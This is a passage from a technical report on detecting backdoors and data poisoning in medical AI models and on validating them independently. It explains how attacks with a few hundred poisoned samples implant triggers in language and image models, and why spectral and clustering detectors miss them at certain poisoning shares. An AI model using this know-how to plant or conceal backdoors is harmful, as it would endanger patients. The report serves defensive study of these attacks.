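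Language models can have the same kind of hidden fault. In Lyu's experiments in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2025), a model classified clinical notes correctly unless they contained a trigger word. A hidden fault doesn't need a trigger, though. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) reports that researchers planted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, and that the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks. A hash check would detect such a change if it was made after the model was approved, but not if it was made before.

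Researchers have proved mathematically that no practical test can find certain specially constructed backdoors. Most experiments use much simpler backdoors, which often leave traces in the model's features.

### How many poisoned samples it takes

Abtahi and colleagues claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care AI system, regardless of the size of its training set. If so, collecting more data would not weaken the attack. However, the best evidence for this comes from general language models, and the evidence for medical ones is much more limited.

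In the main experiment, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250.

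The largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total. Their share of the smallest models' training data was about 20 times larger, but the backdoor worked about equally well at both sizes.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a task. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones were needed to create the backdoor. Earlier studies had also succeeded with few poisoned samples, 100 in one case, but they had not varied the mix of clean and poisoned data. They therefore could not show that the number needed stays constant as the dataset grows.

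None of these models was medical, and producing gibberish is a much simpler fault than missing one disease in one group of patients. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training one poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

The evidence for medical images is weaker still. Abtahi and colleagues write that an image model needs roughly 200 to 400 poisoned samples whether it trains on 10,000 images or a million. They cite the BadNets paper, whose experiments used handwritten digits and traffic signs. For vision transformers, a newer type of image model, their main reference dates from 2018, two years before vision transformers were introduced for image recognition. Their table also cites further studies in a supplement, but its main references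 do not establish that the number stays constant for X-rays.

Tamang's results show that a small number of poisoned images can be enough for X-rays. The training set had 4,708 images, so poisoning 1% of it meant poisoning only about 47. But the study didn't test whether 47 would still be enough in a training set of a million images.

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) set the amount of poison in medical text as a share of the training data. The smallest share that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001% of about 105 billion tokens, or about a million tokens. That is some 1,700 articles of the average length used in the study, well above 500. A developer can reasonably plan for a few hundred poisoned samples, but nobody has shown that this number holds for medical models of every size.

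Abtahi and colleagues estimate, based on expert judgement, that detecting an attack commonly takes 6 to 12 months, though elsewhere in the paper they give 6 to 24 months. Nobody has measured the delay, because there are no confirmed attacks on clinical AI.

### Spectral signatures

Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, can find poisoned training images without anyone knowing what the trigger looks like. Like the Mahalanobis distance, it relies on the model's features. Poisoned images carry the same label as the genuine ones around them, but the model arrives at that label by recognising the trigger, so their features often differ. The method takes one label at a time, such as "normal":

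1. Run all training images with that label through the model and save the features of each. Call the features of image i aᵢ.
2. Compute the average features ā and subtract them from each image's features: ãᵢ = aᵢ − ā.
3. Find the direction v in which the images differ most. (In linear algebra, v is the top right singular vector of the table of ãᵢ values.)
4. Give each image the score sᵢ = (ãᵢ · v)², its squared distance from the average in that direction.
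5. Inspect the images with the highest scores, then repeat the process for the next label.

For example, a model might have only two features. Among clean X-rays labelled normal, the standard deviation is 2 for the first feature and 1 for the second. The trigger raises the second feature by 10 and doesn't affect the first. If 10% of the X-rays labelled normal are poisoned, the average of the second feature rises by 1. A typical clean image is then 1 below that average and a typical poisoned one is 9 above it.

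The first feature's variance (its squared standard deviation) is 4. The second feature's variance was 1, but the gap between clean and poisoned images raises it to 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 10², or 10. The images now vary most in the second feature, so v points in that direction. A typical clean image scores about 1 and a typical poisoned one about 81.

The method fails if there are too few poisoned images. Suppose 250 of 500,000 X-rays labelled normal (0.05%) are poisoned. The second feature's variance rises only from 1 to 1.05, so v points along the first feature instead, where clean and poisoned images look alike. In this example, poisoned images must make up about 3% of the images labelled normal before v changes direction.

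### Activation clustering

Activation clustering, also from 2018, uses the same features but sorts the images into two groups. Tamang's version again takes one label at a time:

1. Save the features of all training images with that label.
2. Reduce each image's features to ten numbers, zᵢ, using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images differ most.
3. Split the images into two groups with the k-means algorithm. It starts with two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images and repeats until the groups stop changing. The aim is to make Σ‖zᵢ − mᵢ‖² small, where mᵢ is the centre of the group that contains image i.
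4. Divide the size of the smaller group by the number of images with that label. If the result is 0.35 or less, flag every image in the smaller group.

The 35% limit is necessary because k-means always produces two groups, even if all the images are clean. It might separate normal X-rays of men from those of women, for example, and without a limit the software would flag the smaller group.

A small group can also have a harmless cause. If 8% of normal X-rays come from a portable scanner, k-means may separate them from the rest. A radiologist can usually read a sample of the flagged images and tell whether the group is poisoned, even if the trigger is invisible, because many of the X-rays labelled normal in a poisoned group will show pneumonia.

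### Combining the two methods

Tamang tested whether a combination of the two methods finds poisoned images better than either alone. The software first replaces each spectral score with its rank among images with the same label, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. It then combines this rank, ŝᵢ, with the clustering flag fᵢ, which is 1 for a flagged image and 0 for any other:

gᵢ = ½ŝᵢ + ½fᵢ

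A flagged image therefore scores at least 0.5, and any other image scores at most 0.5. This ranks images first by clustering result, then by spectral rank within each group.

The medical test used PneumoniaMNIST, a public collection of chest X-rays labelled normal or pneumonia. The other test used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs of animals and vehicles, divided equally among ten labels. Tamang put a white square of 3 × 3 pixels near the corner of some training images and changed their labels to a single target label, which for the X-rays was "normal". These poisoned images made up 0%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the training set. Tamang trained five models for each share and collection, 40 in all, and did not give the detection software the list of poisoned images.

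The table gives averages over the five models. AUROC is another name for AUC, which here measures how well a score separates poisoned images from clean ones.

| Training images poisoned | Poisoned share of target label | Attack success | Found by clustering | Spectral AUROC | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 4% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| X-rays, 5% | 16% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 0.999 |
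| X-rays, 10% | 28% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, the combined score reached an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every poisoning rate. But clustering alone found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images, and Tamang does not claim that the combined score does better.

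The apparent gain over spectral signatures is also misleading, because ranking the images within each label limits the AUROC the spectral method can reach. At 5% poisoning, 235 of the 1,449 X-rays labelled normal were poisoned, so even a perfect method could only give them the top 16% of ranks for that label. The clean X-rays labelled pneumonia have ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1, so about 8% of them would still outrank a typical poisoned image. That limits the AUROC to 0.941. The spectral method reached 0.940, so it had separated poisoned from clean images labelled normal almost perfectly.

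Tamang also tried combining the two methods, treating an image as suspicious only if it was in the flagged group and ranked in the top 10% for its label. In one run at 5% poisoning, this found 145 of the 235 poisoned images, the most it could have found, because the top 10% of 1,449 images is 145. Clustering alone found all 235 with no false alarms.

The X-rays measured only 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 in total, while a typical hospital X-ray has 5 million. The trigger was a solid white square in a fixed place, which is about as easy to detect as a trigger gets. Tamang did not test triggers that researchers have designed to evade detection by spreading faintly across an entire medical image. The result is encouraging for detecting crude backdoors in small images, but it provides little evidence about detecting a carefully made backdoor in a commercial product.

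Clustering also raised false alarms on clean photographs. In two of the five CIFAR-10 runs without poisoning, it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images, and in the other three it flagged none. The cause is unknown. Clustering raised no false alarms on the clean X-rays, but a real hospital archive, with its many scanners and patient groups, may well behave more like CIFAR-10.

### Why both methods failed at 10%

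At 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 97.2% of the time, but clustering found nothing and the spectral score did little better than guessing. The likely cause is that poisoned images had become half of the target label. If the target label originally covers a share q of the dataset, and someone poisons a share p of the dataset and moves it to that label, the poisoned share of the label is:

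p / (q + p)

Each CIFAR-10 label covers 10% of the images, so at 10% poisoning, 5,000 poisoned images joined 5,000 genuine ones under the same label, making the poisoned share 0.10 / 0.20, or 50%. If k-means separated them correctly, each group held about half the images, above the 35% limit, so the software flagged neither. At 5% poisoning, the poisoned share was 0.05 / 0.15, or 33%, just below the limit, and clustering found 96.0% of the poisoned images. For the X-rays, the poisoned share stayed below the limit even at 10% poisoning because "normal" already covered 25.8% of that dataset.

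Tamang confirmed that the software flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs, but did not check how k-means had divided them, so the explanation fits the numbers but is unproven. Raising the limit would not solve the problem. The smaller of two groups can never exceed 50%, so a limit of 50% would flag a group under every label, poisoned or not.

The 35% limit cannot explain the spectral method's failure, since that method doesn't use it, and Tamang gives no cause. The cause may be that the scoring formula squares each image's distance from the average, which removes the sign. In the example with two features, if half the images are poisoned, the average lies midway between the two groups. A typical clean image is 5 below the average and a typical poisoned one is 5 above, so both score 25. Nobody has tested this explanation, but plotting the distances before squaring them would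 be an easy way to do so. Two separate humps would show that the method had distinguished the two groups before squaring removed the difference.

In medical data, this problem could arise with far fewer poisoned images when a finding is rare. If only 300 X-rays in a dataset have a certain label, adding 300 poisoned ones means that half the images with that label are poisoned. But a developer doesn't need a statistical method for so few images, because a radiologist who spends a minute on each could check all 600 in ten hours.

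When a label is common, the poisoned share of its images may instead be too small for spectral signatures to detect. Abtahi and colleagues describe an attack on a hospital archive that adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to a training set of a million, and they recommend spectral signatures as one of the main defences against it. If half of the million images have the target label, only about 0.05% of those are poisoned. In Tamang's tests, the poisoned share of the label was never below about 4%, and the example with two features shows why a much smaller share may go unnoticed.

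A developer would have a better chance of finding the poisoned images by dividing the data into smaller groups before running either method. If the 250 poisoned images all came from one hospital in one month, they might make up 5% or 10% of that hospital's images with the same label for that month. A hospital that regularly retrains its own model would get the same benefit by checking each new batch before adding it to the training set.

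### Without the weights or the training data

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both require the full training set, including any poisoned images, and the trained weights to compute features from it. The developer has both, as does a hospital that trains its own model, but a hospital that buys a finished product usually has neither.

Such a hospital can ask the manufacturer to run the tests and report the results for each label, including how many images the software flagged and what a radiologist found in them. The report should give the hash of the tested weights, so the hospital can confirm that it received the same model. The hospital still has to trust the manufacturer's account. A manufacturer that started from someone else's public model may not have the original training data either.

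Some tests need only the ability to send inputs to a model and read its scores. Lyu describes one such test, TABDet, for language models that sort text into categories. The tester inserts many possible trigger words into ordinary texts and records the score the model gives the correct answer each time. In a backdoored model, the lowest scores are unusually low. A small classifier then uses the pattern of scores to judge whether the model has a backdoor. Training that classifier requires a collection of models already known to be clean or backdoored. The test is also of little use if a product shows only its final answer.

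With images, a hospital can cover one part of an X-ray at a time and see how the model's score changes. Suppose it has 100 X-rays in which the AI missed a pneumonia that a radiologist confirmed. Software divides each image into an 8 × 8 grid, covers one square with a neutral grey and runs the model again, repeating this for every square, which takes 6,400 runs. Covering part of the lung might hide the disease and lower the pneumonia score. If covering a corner that looks empty raises the score from 0.05 to 0.90, something in that corner was causing the model to miss the pneumonia.

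This test can reveal a trigger only if the trigger is in one place and appears in the hospital's own images. It would probably detect the mark from a portable scanner but miss a faint pattern spread over the whole X-ray. It could not detect a backdoor that responds to a patient's age or sex, because no single square contains that information. A positive result may also have an innocent cause. For example, the model may have learned to associate a certain scanner's printed label with healthy patients.

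### Checking a language model's answers

A language model can learn false medical information from ordinary-looking articles in its training data, without any trigger. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls expert screening of large training sets impractical and prohibitively expensive. Developers can instead check the model's answers against a database of medical facts.

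Alber and colleagues tested this approach with models they had poisoned themselves. The study's supplement shows that they trained their own models, with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters, although NYU Langone's summary says they targeted GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. They added medical misinformation written by a chatbot to the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and people then judged the models' answers. Poisoning 0.001% of the training tokens increased harmful answers by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

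The medical benchmarks that failed to detect the poisoning consisted mostly of multiple-choice questions from professional and entrance exams. Such tests probably contain few questions on the poisoned topics, and choosing the right option is a different task from writing a safe answer.

The screen compares each answer with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as two medical concepts and the relation between them, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache". The graph had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 facts, which its makers had extracted automatically from medical papers. The check has four steps:

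1. GPT-4 extracts every medical claim from the answer and writes it in the same three-part form.
2. A second, much smaller language model finds the closest concepts and relation in the graph, so that "lung cancer" matches "lung carcinoma".
3. The software looks up whether the graph contains that combination. If the claim includes a negation, it reverses the result.
4. If the graph doesn't support a claim, the software flags the answer.

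For example, the closest match for the claim "aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke" (a stroke caused by bleeding) would be "aspirin / may treat / haemorrhagic stroke". The graph contains no such fact, so the lookup returns "false". Because the claim is negative, the software reverses the result to "true" and accepts the claim.

The screen flagged 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Together with the published accuracy of 78.1%, these figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful, which is partly why the results look good. They also imply that the screen flagged about 56% of the harmless passages. At that rate, a hospital whose model gave 1,000 harmless answers a day would get about 560 false alarms a day.

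A second graph shows that sensitivity alone can be misleading. It contained few of the relations doctors need, such as the link between appendicitis and the operation that treats it. With this graph, the screen's sensitivity rose to 94.5%, but only because it flagged nearly everything, including about 92% of the harmless passages.

Most of the errors seem to come from extracting the claims and from gaps in the graph. In a test that skipped the extraction, the researchers made claims from the graph's own facts and scrambled half of the claims to make them false. The screen found 98.8% of the false claims and raised no false alarms. A newer language model might extract claims more accurately, but it would not add missing facts to the graph.

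Even with a complete graph, the screen could not detect some dangerous errors. The graph records that a drug may treat a disease, but not at what dose, so an answer that recommends ten times the right amount could pass. The screen checks only what an answer contains, so it would not detect a missing warning. It also has no information about the patient, so it could not have detected the diabetes diagnosis invented for the healthy man in London.

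The graph is another possible target because it was built from published papers. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues) investigates whether text written by a language model could corrupt such graphs. If the same false papers entered both the training data and the graph, the screen would approve the model's false answers. A hospital should therefore keep a fixed, reviewed version of the graph and check new facts before adding them.

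The screen needs only the text of an answer, so a hospital can use it with any language model, including one whose weights the hospital cannot see. But if the hospital uses GPT-4 to extract the claims, it has to send that text to an outside company, which may not be acceptable for patient records.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends that health systems check outputs against biomedical knowledge bases and not rely on benchmark scores alone. Because this check raises so many false alarms, it may work better as a test before installation than as a filter on live answers. The hospital could ask several models the same 1,000 invented questions and compare how often the check flags each model's answers. If it flags about 55% of every model's answers on most subjects but 80% of one model's answers about vaccines, a doctor should read those vaccine answers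 before the hospital installs that model.

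## Setting up validation on outside data and separate computers

The methods described so far leave a hospital relying on things it cannot fully check, such as the developer's test results, the manufacturer's account of the training data, or the hospital's own servers. Validation on outside data and separate computers reduces that reliance. An evaluator runs the approved model and compares its results with diagnoses made without the model.

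### Three kinds of independence

A test can be independent in its data, its infrastructure or its people, and it can have one kind without the others.

External validation tests a model on independent data, meaning cases from hospitals that supplied none of the data used to develop it. It can reveal that the model relies on a peculiarity of the hospital where it was developed, such as the labels printed by that hospital's scanners, or that it fails on patients unlike those it was trained on. The test cases should also be sequestered, meaning the developer has never been able to see or query them. Otherwise, the model may do well only because it was trained on them.

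Independent infrastructure means test computers and software that neither the developer nor the live clinical system controls. It can expose faults in the live system, such as an altered threshold or a bad image converter, because the same image will get a different score on the independent computers. It can also reveal that the developer's own tests used a better model than the one it sells.

Independent evaluators have no stake in a good result. They can expose choices that make the model look better than it is, such as leaving out blurred X-rays, picking the threshold after seeing the results, or reporting only the hospitals where the model did well.

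*MedBench v4* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese medical AI, keeps the correct answers on its operators' server. But in one of its two modes, developers download the questions, run the model on their own computers and upload the results. A developer could use a larger model than the one it sells, or have a doctor correct the answers, and the operators would have trouble noticing. They limit how often developers can submit and tie each submission to a model version, but in this mode they have to rely on the developer to report which version produced the answers.

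*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 131 studies of 36 AI products that analyse eye images. Only 38% of the studies were independent of the manufacturer, and seven products had no published, peer-reviewed evidence. Just 27% of the studies reported the model version, so a hospital often can't tell whether a good result applies to the version it is buying.

### The procedure

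An evaluator can combine all three kinds of independence by working in this order:

1. Fix the model version and record the hash of every component that affects the result.
2. Write the analysis plan.
3. Collect the cases and sequester them.
4. Establish a reference diagnosis for each case.
5. Run the model where the developer cannot see or change anything.
6. Release only the results that the parties agreed on in advance.

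Evaluators usually receive a model as a container, a package that includes the model and the code and software libraries it needs. The hashes should cover the libraries too. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* reports that the PACS-AI team found that different libraries for running the same neural networks processed images differently and gave inconsistent results. The team now ships each model with ten benchmark exams, a form of known-answer test, and each hospital has to reproduce the original predictions before deployment.

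The analysis plan specifies the threshold, the main measure, the patient groups to compare, the reasons for excluding a case, the result that would count as a failure and the number of cases. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs about 140 patients with the disease (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05²). If 5% of X-rays show pneumonia, the evaluator needs to collect about 2,800 X-rays. In the review of eye products, only 22% of the studies included a sample size calculation.

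The plan must also cover cases where the model returns no result. At the Montreal Heart Institute, PACS-AI's models failed on 92 of 607 jobs in the summer of 2026, always because the exam contained no images of the type the model needs. Leaving those exams out is reasonable, but if a model fails on blurred X-rays, leaving those out makes the model look better than it will be in use.

The evaluator sequesters the cases by copying them to storage where the developer has no account, hashing each file and logging every access. The evaluator includes every eligible exam from a fixed period so that no one can select easy ones. Public image collections are unsuitable because developers may have trained on them.

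The reference diagnosis should come from a biopsy, later scans or several experts who read each image without seeing the AI result. In the review of eye products, 22% of the studies compared the product with human readers and had no other reference standard. If such a product correctly flagged a disease that the readers had missed, the result would count as a false alarm. *Validation pipeline for machine learning algorithm assessment for multiple vendors* describes a system that lets several readers label each image. Its developers used it to run three vendors' products on the same local cases behind their own firewall.

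The evaluator then runs the container with the internet connection switched off. The developer can answer questions beforehand but can't log in, watch the cases or send a correction. If the container crashes and needs repair, the evaluator records the repair and hashes the new version.

Releasing case-by-case results would let the developer tune the model to the test. Even overall scores would let the developer do this to some extent if it could request them repeatedly. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its measured accuracy on 1,000 cases has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. A developer who submitted 100 equally good versions with unrelated errors and kept the highest-scoring one would gain about 2.4 points by luck alone. The agreement should also commit everyone to releasing the results even if they are bad.

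### ClinValAI and the Mirai model

*Establishing a validation infrastructure for imaging-based artificial intelligence algorithms before clinical implementation* (2024) recommends that large medical centres test AI products outside their clinical systems before adopting them. It names three obstacles: patient privacy, vendors' intellectual property and technical requirements that differ between models.

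Some of the same researchers then built a test system, which Ramwala, Lowry and colleagues (2024) describe in *ClinValAI*. The hospital keeps its images behind a firewall in the cloud, and vendors send their models as containers. The software first checks each exam against a list of expected images and looks for damaged files. It then scores the exams in parallel batches and looks for any that got no result. The researchers build their processing scripts into the containers because a script fetched from storage during the run could change partway through the study.

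The system was tested on Mirai, an open-source model that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from four standard mammogram views. The test used 26,449 exams from 14,291 patients, taken between 2010 and 2014 at four University of Washington facilities. Outcomes came from Washington State's cancer registry, which covered diagnoses up to the end of 2020. Cancer was diagnosed within five years of 543 exams. The registry records only cancers diagnosed in the state, so a woman who moved away before her diagnosis would be counted as cancer-free.

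Mirai's AUC for five-year risk was 0.70, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 in seven earlier groups of patients from five countries. Much of the difference disappeared when the researchers left out cancers diagnosed within six months, some of which may already have been visible on the mammogram. The AUC was then 0.68, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 elsewhere.

With all exams included, the average predicted five-year risk was close to the true rate. After the exclusion, Mirai appeared to overestimate risk, especially in the early years, at least partly because the exclusion removed 70 of the 88 first-year cancers but left the predictions unchanged. The model's ability to rank patients did not differ significantly by age, race or breast density, but cancer followed only 31 exams of Black women and 33 of Asian women, too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

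This test was independent of Mirai's developers in all three ways, but a hospital looking for tampering or data corruption would need to change parts of it. The researchers modified Mirai's published container to fit their system, so its hash would no longer match the original's. They would have to hash the weights separately to show that the weights were unchanged.

The software also repairs images that lack the field recording which breast they show, filling it in from the list of exams or from a text description. This makes the test of the model fairer, but it would hide a fault that strips that field from images in the live system. An evaluator should therefore count the repairs and report them by scanner.

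### Sending a model to many hospitals

Hospitals can also keep their data and let the model travel, an approach known as federated evaluation. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe an open platform for this. A test on MedPerf has five stages:

1. A committee defines the clinical task and supplies containers that prepare the data and calculate the results.
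2. Each hospital prepares and labels its own cases.
3. Developers register their models as containers.
4. A program at each hospital downloads a model, verifies the container and runs it on the local cases.
5. The hospital reviews the performance figures and decides whether to upload them.

MedPerf's central server stores no patient data and no model code. The hospital's computer doesn't need a network connection while the model runs, which makes it easier to establish what leaves the building. A competition for software that outlines tumours used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. Participants reported limited documentation and error logs that made faults hard to trace.

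Each hospital labels its own cases, so a model may seem to do badly at one hospital only because the experts there draw the edges of tumours differently. The hospitals' right to withhold results can also distort the findings. If the five hospitals where a model did worst kept their figures private, the average of the others would overstate the model's performance. The committee should therefore publish how many hospitals ran each model and how many released results.

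### Silent mode

In silent mode, a hospital runs a model on live cases without showing the results to clinicians. Researchers also call this a shadow trial or silent evaluation (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in context*). The cases are well sequestered because nobody has seen them when the test begins, and the hidden results can't influence the labels. But the model runs on the hospital's own infrastructure, so a bad result can come from either the model or the systems that feed it.

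*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-out cases from the original data. In a silent trial on 523 kidneys at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, its AUC was 0.50 and it flagged every kidney.

The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had an obstructed right kidney. Adding age and affected side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and many of the new ones were PNG files. JPEG compression slightly changes the pixels, and the model had apparently learned to depend on those changes. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, the image-only model's AUC rose to 0.84.

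Because the researchers had tried several fixes on the same cases, they needed new cases to confirm the result. They retrained the model with the first trial's data and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUC was 0.92. Without silent testing, the hospital might have started using a model that recommended surgery for every child.

PACS-AI requires each model to run in silent mode before clinicians can see its results, and it logs the inputs, outputs, time and model version of every run. An audit of its registered models found several with missing files and one whose fact sheet named the wrong type of image. None of these models had reached clinicians.

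CathEF is one model that has completed the process. It uses X-ray video of the heart's arteries to estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. In a live evaluation of 207 patients at two Canadian heart centres, it recognised clearly reduced pumping with an AUC of 0.90. It did worse when the ultrasound scan used as the reference was done more than two days after the X-ray, perhaps because the patient's heart had changed. The evaluation used new data but was not independent of the model's developers, because Robert Avram, who conceived PACS-AI and led its live deployments, was also the first author of the paper that introduced CathEF.

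*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what had happened to patients in the clinic. No formal guidelines for silent trials exist. The leader of an international project to write them would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

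### Running the same cases on two systems

A hospital can distinguish faults in the model from faults in its own systems by running the same cases on its clinical system and an independent one. In a hypothetical example, a hospital copies 1,000 recent chest X-rays directly from its scanners and runs them through its clinical AI system and a separate system at a university. The AI product's weights, code and settings have the same hashes on both systems. The analysis plan allows the two scores for each X-ray to differ by up to 0.05.

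The difference is larger for 12 X-rays, all from one emergency department scanner that took only 40 of the 1,000. If the differences were unrelated to the scanner, the chance of all 12 coming from it would be far below one in a trillion. The scores for its other 28 X-rays also differ slightly, while the scores for all other scanners agree to within 0.001. Since the same model processes every image, the most likely cause is the software that converts this scanner's images before they reach the model.

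To confirm this, the hospital saves each image at the point where it enters the model. The pixels match on the two systems for every scanner except this one. When the university gives its own model the clinical system's converted images, the model reproduces the clinical scores, which rules out a difference in the model or the processor. An engineer finds that the scanner records brightness values up to 16,383, but a converter in the hospital's image gateway cuts off everything above 4,095. The gateway isn't part of the AI product, so the list of hashes doesn't cover it.

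If four of the 12 X-rays lost their flag, the model's overall accuracy would change by at most 0.4 percentage points, and a summary of the results would probably not reveal the fault. Comparing the scores case by case would reveal it and doesn't require expert diagnoses. The hospital does need diagnoses to check whether the scores are right, because two systems can agree and both be wrong. The table shows how to interpret each combination.

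| Do the hashes match? | Do the scores match? | Does the clinical system agree with the true diagnoses as well as expected? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | These cases reveal no fault. A backdoor whose trigger appears in none of them remains possible. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The approved model may be poisoned or unsuited to these patients, both systems may share a fault, or the reference diagnoses may be wrong. |
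| Yes | No | Yes | Something outside the hashed files differs, such as a converter or library. It affects few cases, or the fault is in the independent system. |
| Yes | No | No | If the independent system does well, the fault is probably in the clinical system's data path or computer. If both do badly, there may be a second fault. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The difference between the files has no effect on these cases. It may be a harmless update or a hidden backdoor. |
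| No | Yes | No | The difference between the files probably doesn't explain the errors. A fault common to both systems is more likely. |
| No | No | Yes | The clinical system may have an unrecorded update that works well here, but nobody has validated it. |
| No | No | No | A wrong or altered model or setting is the leading suspect. Rerunning the cases with the approved files would test this. |

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, University of Michigan researchers Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison with real patients. They ran a model that estimates each inpatient's risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection, and hid the scores from clinicians. For a year, the model used data that arrived within eight hours. The researchers later extracted the data for the same 26,864 hospital stays from the research database that had supplied the training data, and ran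 the model again.

The live AUC was 0.767, while the research database gave 0.783 for the same stays. The previous year's AUC, also from the research database, had been 0.778. The researchers could therefore split the loss between the two years into a part due to time and a part due to infrastructure:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016

The change over time slightly improved the AUC, but the different data path lowered it by more. Both effects were small enough to be due to chance. The Brier score worsened mainly because of the change over time.

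The individual scores differed by more than 0.5 for 46 stays, and in 41 of those, the live data path had failed on many days. To find other causes, the researchers replaced one group of live inputs at a time with values from the research database. Replacing the patients' past medications had the largest effect, raising the AUC from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the study.

A hospital can use the same substitution to trace a discrepancy, but it should not assume the research database is right. Staff correct and backdate records, so the database may contain information that nobody had when the live model made its prediction.

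### Cost, privacy and the vendor's model

Running a model takes much less time than having radiologists review the images. PACS-AI's slowest angiography model takes about 18 seconds per exam, so 1,000 exams would take five hours on one machine. Two radiologists who each spend three minutes on each of 1,000 X-rays need 100 hours between them, plus time to settle their disagreements. The equipment can still be expensive, because each PACS-AI site needs graphics processors with at least 48 gigabytes of memory and its own connection to the hospital's archive and network. Renting cloud computers avoids the initial purchase, but someone still has to adapt each container.

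Negotiating legal agreements can take longer than running the test. Karargyris and colleagues write that hospitals often need several months or more to agree on terms for sharing data. MedPerf aims to shorten these negotiations with a standard agreement, since patient data never leave the hospital. A privacy assessment of PACS-AI under Québec law found no structural barrier, partly because the platform runs on the hospital's premises. *VAI-B*, a platform for testing breast imaging AI with data from several centres, combines cloud computing with other storage to meet each centre's privacy rules.

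Removing patients' identities from images can make faults harder to trace. *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* describes a UK teaching hospital that copies de-identified images to a separate server, where staff will be able to test vendors' products without affecting clinical systems. If the de-identification software in the invented example had also deleted the scanner's name, the hospital could not have traced the 12 discrepancies to that scanner. Replacing the name with a code would protect patients and still let the hospital identify the scanner.

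Vendors worry that a hospital could copy their model. ClinValAI supports licence files that let a vendor control the use of its container. Checking the licence over the internet would undermine the test, because the vendor would know when the container was running and data could leave over the open connection. An offline licence with an expiry date avoids both problems. In 2023, Karargyris and colleagues listed stronger protection of models as still in development.

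Some vendors offer a model only through their own servers. MedPerf can accommodate these models, but the test then no longer runs on independent infrastructure, and the evaluator cannot hash the weights. The vendor also receives the test cases, which are then no longer sequestered, so the evaluator needs new ones for the next test.

### Shared components

If the university in the invented example had received its images through the hospital's gateway, both systems would have used the damaged versions and all 1,000 scores would have matched. The evaluator should therefore copy images from the scanner, or from as close to it as possible.

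This problem is common because shared software is convenient. *Bringing AI to the clinic* describes a hospital platform called IMAGR that is used for both routine clinical work and research, including validating products on local data. A faulty update to the platform could affect both. In MedPerf, every hospital in a test uses the same data preparation container. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) notes that MedPerf uses these containers to bring different hospitals' data into a common form. If a container mixed up left and right, all 32 hospitals could report the same error, which would look like a weakness of the model.

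A reasonable compromise is to run all the cases with the vendor's exact container and repeat perhaps 100 of them with an image converter that someone else wrote. Using different software for everything would produce hundreds of discrepancies from harmless differences.

The two systems can also share people and accounts. If one administrator has passwords for both systems, an intruder who steals those passwords can change both.

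An evaluator can test for shared components by planting a fault. With the hospital's agreement, an engineer inverts 20 of the 1,000 test images on the clinical side, after the point where the two paths are supposed to separate. The engineer doesn't tell the people who compare the scores. If they find no discrepancy in those 20 cases, either the paths aren't separate or the comparison doesn't work.

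## What outside validation can and cannot reveal

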